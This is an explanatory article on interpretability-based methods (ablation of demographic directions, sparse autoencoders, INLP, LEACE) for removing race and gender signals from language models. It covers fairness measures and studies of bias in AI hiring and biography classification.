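# Removing race and gender signals from inside language models to make classifiers and decisions fairer

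## What it means to remove race or gender from a model's computation

Removing race or gender from a language model's computation means finding the numbers that represent the attribute while the model runs, and changing them so that they no longer affect the answer. Researchers try this because models that screen résumés, sort biographies or assess patients sometimes decide differently for people who differ only in race or gender. In one example from *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet the same résumé under two names. It described an IT specialist with a military background and a degree in electrical engineering. The model recommended an interview when the name was Tamika Williams but not when it was Todd Baker. Its explanations listed similar strengths and doubts both times, and neither mentioned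 race or gender.

Race and gender are protected attributes, personal characteristics that should not affect the decision. The prompt in this case already included an instruction not to discriminate. Such an instruction, called an anti-bias prompt, changes only the input text, whereas an internal edit changes the computation the model performs on that text.

### Two ways a model takes part in a decision

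In some systems, the language model only turns a text into numbers, and a separate classifier turns those numbers into a label. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) built such a classifier on Pythia-70M, a small open model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. The classifier was linear, meaning that it multiplied each number by a weight, added up the products and compared the total with a threshold. The training biographies came only from male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could label them all correctly from gender alone. Gender here is a spurious feature, a signal that predicts the label in the training data but isn't a legitimate reason for the decision.

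Other systems have no separate classifier. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring test, the prompt contains the job description, the résumé and a request for a Yes or No answer, which the model produces as it would any other word. Any link between race and the answer then comes from the model's own training or from the way the prompt interacts with it.

Each biography has a correct label, so researchers can count the small classifier's mistakes and retrain it after an edit. Nobody knows the correct answer for a résumé, so researchers can only compare the answers that the same résumé gets under different names.

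### Activations, layers and directions

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and it revises this list in a series of steps called layers. The list for one token at one layer is an activation. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer each layer adds its output to the running list and overwrites nothing. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, give the rule, which in simplified form is:

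activation after layer *n* = activation after layer *n* − 1 + attention output + feed-forward output

In each layer, the attention part brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward part transforms what is already there. Both add their results to the residual stream, the running list of numbers for each token that every later layer works from. The residual stream is a convenient place for an edit because a change at one point affects everything computed from it afterward. But if the name "Tamika" is at one position and the edit changes only another, the edit can fail because attention can copy the signal back in at the next layer.

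A single number in the list seldom stands for a single concept, so researchers often look for directions instead. Barez and colleagues describe units that respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. An activation of 4,000 numbers is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, and a direction is an arrow in that space, a fixed mixture of all the numbers. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) recount the best-known example, from 2013 work on word vectors, in which the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". If that holds, the same arrow leads from the male to the female version of many words.

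How far this holds is less certain. Lee and colleagues note that one set of word vectors solved 75% of the questions in one collection of such analogies but under 30% in a larger one. There is plenty of evidence that models represent some concepts, including gender, as directions, but they don't represent every concept this way. Some models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle. "Gender" also covers different things in different experiments. One study turned "king" into "queen", while another looked at sentences about a nurse, and a direction that works for the first may not work for the second. Similarly, a direction found in short invented sentences may not work on real résumés.

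### Finding a demographic direction and removing it

The usual way to find the arrow is to subtract averages. Researchers run the model on many inputs that signal group A and many that signal group B, matched as closely as possible in everything else. They average the activations of each group at a given layer and take the difference:

*d* = (mean activation for A) − (mean activation for B)

Dividing *d* by its length gives the demographic direction *u*, an arrow of length one. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 4) for group A and (1, 4) for group B. The difference is (4, 0) and its length is 4, so *u* = (1, 0), because the averages differ only in the first number.

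To see how much of *u* a particular activation *v* contains, one multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The result, written *v*·*u*, is the component of *v* along *u*. Zero ablation subtracts that component:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u*)*u*

For *v* = (3, 4) and *u* = (1, 0), the component of *v* along *u* is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3. Subtracting 3 × (1, 0) leaves *v*′ = (0, 4). The first number in every other activation also becomes zero, so the groups no longer differ on average along *u*. The second number, which might reflect years of experience, doesn't change.

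In real activations, the difference of the averages includes whatever else separates the two sets of inputs, so if experience partly lies along *u*, the edit removes some of that too. Setting the component to zero can also give later layers a value that rarely occurs in ordinary text. In the toy example, the groups average 5 and 1 along *u*, so zero is below both averages. Affine concept editing avoids this by moving the component to a chosen reference value, such as the midpoint of 3. Removing one direction may still leave traces of race in others. Some methods of concept erasure come with a mathematical guarantee that no linear classifier can recover the attribute afterwards.

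Researchers also use this kind of direction for steering, mainly to find out what it does. Steering adds a fixed multiple of the direction to each activation, which moves both groups by the same amount and leaves the distance between them unchanged at that layer.

### Sparse autoencoders

The subtraction of averages requires researchers to name the attribute in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few ingredients out of a very large stock:

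activation = (strength₁ × feature vector₁) + (strength₂ × feature vector₂) + … + constant + error

Training rewards the SAE for rebuilding the activation closely and penalises it for using many features at once, so nearly all features have a strength of zero on any one token. Marks and colleagues gave their SAEs 64 times as many features as the activation has numbers. Nobody assigns meanings to the features beforehand, so a person interprets a feature by reading the passages where it is strongest and judging what they have in common. Sometimes this is something simple, such as "female pronouns".

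Ablating one SAE feature means setting its strength to zero and leaving every other term unchanged, including the error. Suppose an activation consists of 2 × "female pronouns" plus 5 × "hospital work" plus the constant and the error. Ablating the first feature subtracts 2 × its vector and leaves the rest. If the feature's strength is already zero, nothing changes, so the edit is narrower than zero ablation along a direction, which alters almost every activation at least slightly. Before deciding which features to ablate, researchers can also trace the ones that most affect a given output and map them as a feature circuit.

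Editing SAE features doesn't change the error term, which is the part of the model's activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. In the SAEs of Marks and colleagues, this term accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations, and any gender signal in it remains after every gender feature is ablated. Barez and colleagues list other weaknesses of SAEs. A general feature sometimes fails to activate because a more specific feature activates instead, so a feature labeled "woman" may not activate for every woman. Two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features. Failing to find a race feature in an SAE is therefore weak evidence that the model has no information about race.

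### Three measures of fairness

The name-swap gap is the difference in the rate of favourable decisions between otherwise identical applications whose names signal different groups. If a model recommends interviews for 60% of résumés under one set of names and 54% of the same résumés under another, the gap is six percentage points. The measure is based on counterfactual fairness, which requires that the decision stay the same when only the protected attribute changes. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) points out that comparing two résumés that differ only in the name comes close to applying this definition.

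Statistical parity is a different standard. It requires that the same share of real applicants be selected from each group, even if the groups differ in other ways. *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (2025) applies a related rule of thumb from American employment law, the four-fifths rule, in a study of recruitment. Under this rule, a hiring rate below 0.8 of the highest group's rate counts as evidence of disparate impact.

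An invented pool of twenty applicants, ten from group A and ten from group B, shows how much the two measures can differ. In group A, six applicants have at least five years of experience, one has three or four years, and three have less. In group B, three have at least five years, three have three or four, and four have less. One model requires five years of experience for everyone. Another requires five years for applicants with group A names but only three for those with group B names.

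| | Five years for everybody | Five years for A names, three for B names |
|---|---|---|
| Group A applicants selected | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Group B applicants selected | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| All 20 résumés under A names | 9 selected | 9 selected |
| All 20 résumés under B names | 9 selected | 13 selected |
| Name-swap gap | 0 points | 20 points |

Names never affect the first model's decisions, yet it selects group B at half the rate of group A and so fails the four-fifths rule. The second model selects both groups at equal rates but treats identical résumés differently.

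In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) found related patterns in real models. They generated about 60,900 résumés from American population statistics, so that education and experience varied with gender and race roughly as they do among working people. Eight models then scored the résumés for five occupations. In six of 120 test cases, a disparity arose only through education and experience, which American law may allow if the employer can show that the criteria are necessary for the job. In six other cases, the direct effect of race or gender and its effect through the résumé's contents nearly cancelled out, so an auditor who compared only average scores would have passed those models.

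Removing race from the activations is meant to close the name-swap gap. It cannot make up for unequal experience in the pool, and it can make selection rates less equal. If an edit turned the second model in the table into the first, group B's selection rate would fall from 60% to 30%.

Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst. It applies where correct labels exist, and it reveals failures that an average hides. For example, a set of 100 biographies might describe 45 female nurses, 45 male professors, five male nurses and five female professors. A classifier that uses only gender, labeling every woman a nurse and every man a professor, gets 90 right, but its worst-group accuracy is zero because it mislabels every male nurse and female professor.

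### Present, used, and worth removing

Three claims about a protected attribute are easy to confuse, but each needs its own evidence: that someone can read the attribute from the model's activations, that the model uses it in the decision, and that removing it changes decisions.

It is easiest to show that race or gender can be read from a model's activations. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the attribute from the activations, and high accuracy means that the information is there. Barez and colleagues stress that this does not show that the model uses the information, because later layers may never draw on it. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025), the open model Gemma-2-9B identified gender from names 87.3% of the time and race up to 94.9%. Yet ablating one set of gender features in the same study cut a measure of bias about professions by 6%, while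 accuracy on names rose slightly. A model can become less biased and still contain information about gender, so a successful probe after an edit does not prove that the edit failed.

To show that the model uses the attribute, researchers have to intervene on its activations. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed a property from the activations and measured how the model's performance on its main task changed. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets out the test in four steps: check that the property is present, remove it and see whether performance drops, compare the drop with the effect of removing the same amount of random information, and put the property back to see whether performance returns. The random comparison is essential because removing enough information of any kind will disturb a model. Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged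 behaviour does not prove the model ignores the information, because it may be using a second copy elsewhere in the activations.

A change in decisions after an edit does not show that the model normally uses the edited signal to decide. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) built a direction for expertise by subtracting the average activation for novices' sentences ("I'm just starting to learn about this topic") from the average for experts' sentences. In three open models, a user's stated race, gender or income shifted the activations along this direction, even when the question stayed the same. In a separate hiring test with 111 résumés, hiring rates did not differ significantly between demographic groups. Steering along the direction still changed hiring rates greatly. In Llama-3-8B, steering towards "novice" cut the rate from 95.3% to 41.2%.

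Fuentes and Mueller conclude that behavioural tests underestimate bias, and that bias now hidden could surface under other conditions. They may be right, but their hiring results do not establish this. Steering may shift the model's activations much more than any name does. In Llama-3-8B, the candidates the model rejected often scored higher on the expertise direction than those it accepted, so steering along that direction could change the decision even if the model does not ordinarily rely on it.

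## What anti-bias instructions and anonymised applications leave behind

Editing a model's activations requires access to its internals, which customers of most commercial models don't have. An anti-bias prompt takes one extra sentence, and anonymising an application only requires deleting the name, race and gender before giving it to the model. An internal edit is therefore worth making only where these simpler measures fall short.

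### The first tests of instructions

In 2023, instructing a model not to discriminate looked almost sufficient to prevent bias in its decisions. For *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) used a language model to write 70 yes-or-no questions about people, such as whether to approve a mortgage, grant parole or make a job offer. Yes was always the favourable answer for the person. They filled in each question with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, and gave the resulting 9,450 prompts to Anthropic's Claude 2.0.

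Their measure was the log odds of a yes, the logarithm of the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. A group's discrimination score is its log odds minus those of a white 60-year-old man. If he has a 50% chance of a yes, a group with a score of +1.0 has a 73% chance. With no instruction, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and all the non-white groups, and disfavoured people over 60.

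The researchers then added sentences to the prompt. One of the most effective stated that the full profile appeared only because of a technical quirk, and asked for the decision the model would make from a redacted version. Another stated that discrimination was illegal. Each cut the average score to about 0.15, which would turn a 50% chance into about 54%. The new answers still correlated at about 92% with the original ones, so the model had not begun to give everyone the same answer.

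Veldanda, Grob and colleagues (2023), in *Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, found no significant race or gender gap in how language models judged résumés, even without an anti-bias sentence in the prompt. They took 334 résumés from IT, teaching and construction and made four versions of each, with white or African American and male or female names. GPT-3.5, Google's Bard and Claude then judged whether each résumé suited a job category. Other personal details did affect the results. When a résumé mentioned pregnancy, maternity leave or support for a political party, the share of suitable résumés that Claude accepted often changed by more than 30%. Veldanda and colleagues suspect that developers had already trained the models to avoid the most obvious biases.

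Their test was also too small to detect a modest gap, since each occupation had only about 110 résumés. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) later ran 24,024 pairs of otherwise identical applications through each of 14 models and found that GPT-3.5 favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points.

### Instructions against a truly blinded decision

Tamkin and colleagues compared answers with and without the instruction, but the prompts included race and gender in both cases. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, also tested prompts without that information. They rewrote 65 of the scenarios in eight versions, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups, and added a blinded version that used "they" and did not mention race or gender. They could then measure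 how far each answer was from the same model's answer to the blinded version.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Judge only a redacted copy placed after the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The figures are average distances from the blinded answer, in log odds. Every instruction increased the distance. The first three instructions reduced the differences between groups, but both models still favoured Black people. With the redacted copy, the group differences were no longer significant.

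These results are compatible because an instruction can move everyone in the same direction. Suppose a model's answer has log odds of 0 when the application is blinded, 0 when the applicant is a man and +1 when the applicant is a woman. If an instruction moves the last two to +3, the gap disappears, but both answers are now further from the blinded one. Something like this happened when Christian and Mazor told the models to ignore race and gender, and both models became more inclined to say yes. In some scenarios the bias also reversed. GPT-4.1 favoured men for a scholarship at first, but favoured women when it was told to answer as if it did not know the applicant's gender.

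Distances in log odds can exaggerate the practical effect. A move from 5 to 10 raises the probability of a yes only from 99.3% to 99.995%, so the decision stays the same. Comparing with the blinded answer is still useful for internal edits, because an edit that closes the name-swap gap may also have made the model more lenient or harsher with everyone, and only this comparison would show that.

In other tests, instructions had smaller effects than in Claude 2.0. Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, put Tamkin and colleagues' questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in English and Dutch. The best instruction cut the gap between the most and least favoured groups by 27% on average. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave 120 résumés to seven older models. The models were 14.46% more likely to hire women than otherwise identical men,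 but most offered women lower pay. Adding a sentence about fairness did not consistently reduce either bias, though the sentence also appealed to the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion, which could lead a model to favour women. Asking the models to explain their decisions did no better, and it made them up to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

### Stereotypes that survive the prompt

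*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) studied occupational stereotypes with a grammar task in which the model reads a sentence containing two occupations and a pronoun, then decides which person the pronoun refers to. For each of 40 occupations, the researchers compared how often the model picked it when the pronoun was male and when it was female. In Meta's Llama 3 8B, the difference averaged 27.8 percentage points. An anti-bias instruction lowered it only to 25.8, and two methods that had the model explain or reconsider its answer raised it to about 29.

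Two other methods worked much better on this model. One asked the question with neutral placeholders in place of the gendered words, then asked again with the original words, and reduced the gap to 5.7 points. The other began the prompt with a reversed stereotype, such as that most drummers are women, and reduced the gap to 9.3 points.

Neither method worked in all four models that Sivakumar and colleagues tested. They judged this by bias transfer, the correlation between a model's occupational gaps when it continues a text and its gaps when it answers a prompted question. With placeholders, the correlation fell to 0.69 in Llama 3 8B but stayed at 0.88 or higher in the other three. But correlation measures the pattern of the gaps and not their size, so it would still be 1 if a prompt shrank every occupation's gap by nine-tenths. The finding is good evidence that instructions rarely change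 which occupations a model associates with men or women, but weaker evidence about how much bias remains.

Instructions have also failed when the bias arose during the task. *AI Hiring Bias Is Worse Than We Thought*, from the newsletter lipgloss2llms, describes an experiment in which researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago had ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini fill 20 kinds of job with candidates from four fictional ethnic groups. All the groups were equally likely to succeed at any job, but the models were not told this. They received feedback after each hire, and over 40 rounds every model came to choose certain groups more often for certain jobs. When the researchers told a model that it was being unfair, its reply could acknowledge the criticism, but its choices stayed the same.

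A demographic direction computed beforehand from American names would probably miss a preference like this, because the groups are invented and the model learns the preference during the conversation. Giving the model more relevant information about the candidates may work better. In a follow-up task about resettling people in Canadian cities, the models relied less on ethnicity when given each person's age, education and employment history. Irrelevant details such as hair colour did not help.

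Anti-bias instructions also fail in some small open models, and Karvonen and Marks found that they fail in hiring prompts that include details about the company. In clinical decisions, however, instructions have outperformed ablation.

### What anonymising removes

Anonymising works completely if nothing left in the text reveals the attribute. Christian and Mazor's blinded scenarios met this condition because they were short and the researchers controlled every word. When a model received the full scenario and the answer from a blinded copy of itself, it usually adopted that answer. Significant bias for or against any group disappeared, and the model's answers were closer to the blinded ones than with any instruction alone.

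The models were less reliable when they had to redact the prompts themselves. When instructed to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in 33% of the prompts it wrote for its blinded copy, and Qwen left them in 78%. The models also queried the blinded copy in fewer than a third of cases.

Removing only some of the signals of gender can leave some of the bias. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, Rozado (2026) asked models to choose between two candidates for promotions, university places, loans and other benefits. Each candidate had a field stating their gender and a name that matched it. Most models chose women slightly more often. Removing the field narrowed the gap but did not close it, probably because the names were still there. In a second experiment, on ethnicity, the gap was extremely small to begin with and vanished when the field was removed, even though the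 names remained. Both experiments tested the removal of a single label, so they don't show how well full anonymisation would work.

Even a résumé with no name or pronoun can contain traces of gender. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) summarises a study of AI-written résumés published in PNAS in November 2026. Six language models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, with the applicant's gender assigned at random in the prompt. After the researchers removed direct references to gender, a classifier still identified the assigned gender with 81% accuracy.

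The clues were in the choice of words. According to El Comercio's *La IA refleja estereotipos de género al hacer currículos*, the résumés written for women had 31.1% more terms about language skills, 10% more about an agreeable personality and 5.1% fewer associated with ambitious positions. The models had gender information when they wrote these résumés, so the 81% figure may not apply to résumés that people write themselves. It also doesn't show that a screening model would use the clues.

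The case for an internal edit over anonymising is strongest when a screening model infers from many small clues that an applicant is a woman. An edit could remove that inference without deleting the clues, some of which describe real skills. But if the model scores ambition higher than agreeableness, the gender disparity would remain after the edit, because it does not depend on inferring gender.

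### Which groups the models favour

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models on hiring decisions across 177 occupations and found that their bias differed from a biased employer's, contrary to what many people would expect. The study used American labour-market data to generate 100 candidates for each occupation, then made eight versions of each candidate's résumé, covering every combination of male or female, Black or white, and disabled or not disabled. A block near the top stated all three attributes. Each model then chose between two candidates in each of 70,800 pairs.

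Because the candidates in a pair also differed in their qualifications, the researchers had to separate the effects statistically. In simplified form, their equation is:

log odds of choosing candidate 1 = demographic effects + effects of qualifications + effect of the order of presentation

Each term depends on the difference between the two candidates. Among the 20 models with post-training, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions and conform to human preferences, being female added 0.119 to the log odds, being Black added 0.079, and having a disability subtracted 0.066. Wang and colleagues convert these figures to selection rates 13% higher for women, 8% higher for Black candidates and 6% lower for disabled candidates. At 13%, a woman is chosen over an equally qualified man about 53 times in 100.

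Human employers showed different biases in the field experiments that Wang and colleagues use for comparison. Equally qualified Black applicants received 32% fewer positive responses than white applicants, disabled applicants received 41% fewer than others, and women had a 4% advantage. The models favoured Black applicants over white ones, favoured women more than employers did, and penalised disabled applicants much less.

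To find out where the pattern came from, the researchers compared ten post-trained models with the versions that existed before post-training. The reported changes imply roughly these differences in selection, relative to an otherwise identical candidate:

| Candidate | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Female | +3% | +13% |
| Black | +2% | +10% |
| Disabled | −3% | −8% |

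Post-training increased the three effects by 396%, 413% and 152%, measured in log odds. Part of this increase has little to do with demographics, because before post-training the models barely responded to the résumés and chose almost at random. Post-training also increased the weight of every qualification, by 235% to 352%. The advantages for women and Black candidates therefore grew somewhat faster than the weight of qualifications, while the penalty for disability grew more slowly.

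In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar and colleagues found that instruction tuning, a form of post-training, hardly altered a model's stereotypes. In Mistral 7B, the average occupational gap fell from 40.9 to 34.1 points, and the pattern across occupations stayed nearly the same. This finding need not contradict the previous result, because the two studies measured different behaviour. A model can associate carpenters with men when it interprets a pronoun and still favour a woman who applies for a carpentry job.

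Wang and colleagues also looked for the change inside Olmo-3-32B, an open model. They altered one demographic label in a résumé and measured how far the activation moved towards choosing that candidate. Post-training made almost no difference to this measure in the early layers. By the final layer, it had shifted the effect of race and gender labels towards selection and that of disability labels slightly away from it. The method measures only the part of the activation that already points towards one of the two answers, so the early layers may well contain the label in another form.

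### What the direction of bias means for an edit

If a model favours Black candidates, removing race from its computation will make it select them less often, and an evaluator who expected the edit to help them would wrongly record a failure. Researchers can move both groups' activations to the same reference value without knowing which group the model favours, but they need to know this before adding a fixed bonus for one group. A bonus based on studies of human employers would widen the racial gap that Wang and colleagues found.

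Their results also suggest that each attribute needs its own edit. The effects of gender, race and disability were additive, with no significant interactions, so a model stripped of race and gender signals would probably still penalise disabled candidates.

The direction of the bias varies between models and has changed over time. Gao and colleagues signalled race and gender only through names, and asked each model for a yes or no on each applicant. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured white and male names. Models from 2024 onwards either had no significant racial gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points in Llama-3.1-8B. Most of these models also favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant race or gender gap, so an edit would have had no significant average difference to remove.

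The size of the effect also depends on how the prompt signals the group. In Huijzer and Chen's English prompts, GPT-4o's log odds of answering yes were 0.327 higher for a person described as African American than for one described as European American. The difference was 0.157 when only the name suggested race. The effect for women fell from 0.107 when gender was stated to almost zero when only the name suggested it. Wang and colleagues stated the group in an explicit block, which may therefore produce larger effects than a real résumé would. The format of the decision can also change the result. Rozado describes an earlier study in which models preferred women when comparing two candidates but came close to parity when assessing one résumé at a time.

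The wording of the job advertisement can even reverse the bias. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, had six small open models rate how well a job suited a candidate. The models rated women lower when the advertisement used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and wording about collaboration and support partly reversed the penalty. They rated non-white candidates lower when the advertisement used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit". Kitahara and Yamaguchi also cite a 2024 audit in which systems that retrieve résumés by comparing numerical representations of text favoured white-associated names in 85% of comparisons. These systems don't produce a yes or no, so post-training that changes how a chatbot answers may not affect them.

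Averages can hide opposite biases too. In the PNAS study, the mean screening gap between men and women was close to zero, but women were disadvantaged in some male-dominated occupations and favoured in some female-dominated ones. Someone testing an edit only on the average gap would see almost nothing to correct.

Differences in opposite directions can also cancel out within a single occupation or model. In Gao and colleagues' test of Llama-3.1-8B, the two names in a pair led to different decisions in 3,643 of 24,024 cases, or about 15%. Roughly 2,180 of these favoured the Black name and 1,460 the white name, leaving a net gap of only 3.01 percentage points. Some of the reversals may have nothing to do with race, because any small change in the text can flip a borderline decision. Comparing pairs of names from the same racial group would show how many.

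## Erasing gender from classifiers of professional biographies

Predicting a person's profession from a short biography has become a standard test of methods for removing gender from a model. The task is convenient because many of the classifiers work from a single list of numbers per text, so there is only one place to edit. Most of the experiments use a dataset from *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019). Tests of SHIFT, a method in which a person inspects a classifier's features and switches off the irrelevant ones, also draw on this dataset.

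### What remained after deleting names and pronouns

De-Arteaga and colleagues searched a public archive of web pages for lines that begin with a name, followed by "is a" and a job title. They kept 397,340 biographies from the 28 most common occupations, ranging from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. They then used a classifier to predict each person's occupation from the text after the first sentence. The gender labels come from the pronouns in the biographies, so they cover only men and women.

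The researchers measured the true-positive gap, which is the difference between how often a classifier recognised men and women in the same occupation. One classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female surgeons. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but 11.6% of those the classifier found, so a recruiter using it to find surgeons would see a smaller share of women than the data contained. Across occupations, the classifiers tended to do worse on whichever gender was rarer in that occupation.

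Deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" narrowed the gaps and left accuracy roughly unchanged, but some large gaps remained. Across three types of classifier, the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell only from 0.82–0.86 to 0.71–0.74. A separate classifier could still identify the person's gender in up to 68.2% of the scrubbed biographies, compared with 50% for guessing.

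Without pronouns, the strongest clues to gender were words such as "women", "husband" and "mother". The occupation classifier gave more weight to the word "women" than before in every occupation. Too many words correlate with gender to delete them all.

### Removing one direction after another

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, left the text alone and edited the numbers computed from it. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works on embeddings, which here are the lists of numbers that summarise each biography:

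1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the embeddings.
2. Treat the classifier's weights as a direction, and set every embedding's component along it to zero. This is zero ablation, and it makes the classifier useless.
3. Train a new gender classifier on the edited embeddings and remove its direction as well.
4. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the more common gender.

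The name comes from step 2, because a classifier's nullspace is the set of embeddings for which its weighted sum is zero. After the last round, the researchers refit the profession classifier to the edited embeddings.

The directions come from data because people are bad at guessing them. In a test on word vectors, Ravfogel and colleagues removed ten directions chosen by hand, such as the difference between "woman" and "man", and a linear classifier could still sort words by gender with 80.7% accuracy. With ten rounds of INLP instead, accuracy was 54.4%.

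The one change for the biographies was that they trained the gender classifier in each round on people from a single, randomly chosen profession. Otherwise the method might hide gender across the whole dataset but leave it detectable within a profession such as nursing.

| How the text becomes numbers | Profession accuracy, before and after | Average true-positive gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|
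| Word counts | 78.2% → 80.1% | 0.203 → 0.124 |
| Sum of word vectors | 78.1% → 73.0% | 0.184 → 0.089 |
| BERT, an early transformer | 80.9% → 75.2% | 0.184 → 0.095 |

The average is a root mean square over the professions, so 0.184 means a typical gap of about 18 percentage points. INLP roughly halved the gap for BERT, but accuracy fell by 5.7 points. With word vectors, INLP lowered the correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women to 0.425. De-Arteaga and colleagues had lowered it only to 0.71 by deleting names and pronouns, which INLP left in the text.

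However, INLP can remove much of an embedding. For BERT, it used 300 gender classifiers, each of which can remove one of the embedding's 768 dimensions. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found that removing far fewer dimensions can be enough. On word vectors, they removed only the difference between the two groups' averages, which hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. It also changed the similarities between other words less than INLP did.

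### Equal averages and the smallest edit

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* why one removal can be enough. Training a linear classifier to predict gender gains nothing over a constant guess exactly when the average embedding is the same for men and women. A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average embedding. If the two averages are the same, every linear classifier gives men and women the same average score, and none can beat the constant guess. If they differ, a classifier that puts a small weight on the direction of the difference will beat it.

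The proof covers only classifiers that minimise a convex loss, as logistic regression does, so a threshold set by hand may still separate men from women. Suppose every man scores 0, nine women in ten score −1 and the tenth scores 9. Both groups average 0, so logistic regression learns nothing about gender from the score, but a threshold of −0.5 would separate 90% of the women from all the men. The guarantee is also exact only for the data used to compute the averages.

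Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the embeddings least, measured by the average squared distance, among all edits that multiply by a fixed matrix and add a constant. For two groups, the formula is:

*x*′ = *x* − *d* · [*d*ᵀ*S*⁻¹(*x* − *m*)] / [*d*ᵀ*S*⁻¹*d*]

Here *x* is an embedding, *d* is the difference between the group averages and *m* is the overall average. *S* is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number in the embeddings varies and how the numbers vary together. The fraction is a single number that determines how far to move the embedding along *d*. The edit leaves the overall average at *m*, which is a reference value like the one in affine concept editing.

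Take embeddings of two numbers, with *m* = (0, 0), *d* = (2, 0) and *S* = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. Each number has a variance of 2, and the two tend to rise together. For *x* = (3, 1), the calculation is:

- *S*⁻¹ = ⅓ × [[2, −1], [−1, 2]], so *S*⁻¹*x* = (5/3, −1/3)
- *d*ᵀ*S*⁻¹*x* = 2 × 5/3 = 10/3
- *d*ᵀ*S*⁻¹*d* = 2 × 4/3 = 8/3
- *x*′ = (3, 1) − (10/3 ÷ 8/3) × (2, 0) = (3, 1) − 1.25 × (2, 0) = (0.5, 1)

Zero ablation along *d* would give (0, 1), deleting all of the first number, including the part unrelated to gender. LEACE keeps the part of the first number that the second predicts. The covariance is half the variance, so a second number of 1 predicts a first number of 0.5, and LEACE would give (0.5, 1). Both edits make the group averages equal, but the average squared change is 2 for zero ablation and 1.5 for LEACE.

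LEACE removed a single dimension from BERT embeddings of the biographies, after which logistic regression could predict gender no better than chance. Profession accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the average gap in true-positive rates between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when Belrose and colleagues refitted the profession classifier to the edited embeddings, accuracy recovered to 78.1% and the gap rose to 0.158, which erased most of the improvement in fairness even though linear classifiers still could not predict gender better than chance.

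### Objections that LEACE answers

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019), the best-known criticism of this kind of editing, is older than both methods. It examined two sets of word vectors that other researchers had tried to free of gender bias. One group had removed the direction from "she" to "he" from existing vectors, and the other had trained new vectors that concentrated gender in a single number, which users could drop.

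Both debiasing methods had succeeded by their own measure, since words like "nurse" were no longer closer to "she" than to "he". But "nurse" was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". When Gonen and Goldberg had an algorithm sort the 1,000 most gendered words into two clusters without labels, the clusters matched the words' original gender bias with 92.5% accuracy for one method's embeddings and 85.6% for the other's. They warned that a résumé classifier could learn to favour men from such associations even if it were "oblivious" to gender.

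INLP and LEACE partly address this problem because they learn from labelled examples instead of relying on a pair of pronouns. When Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the tests after 35 rounds of INLP, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100% to 49.3%, and the clusters no longer matched gender. But the correlation between a profession's original bias and the share of its nearest neighbours that had been male- or female-biased fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

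In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) criticised the gender classifiers on which INLP depends. If most nurses in the data are women, a classifier trained to predict gender will probably also use signs of nursing. The researchers proved that this can happen even when the true signs of gender are enough to predict it perfectly. Erasing the direction the classifier learned then removes some information about profession and leaves some about gender.

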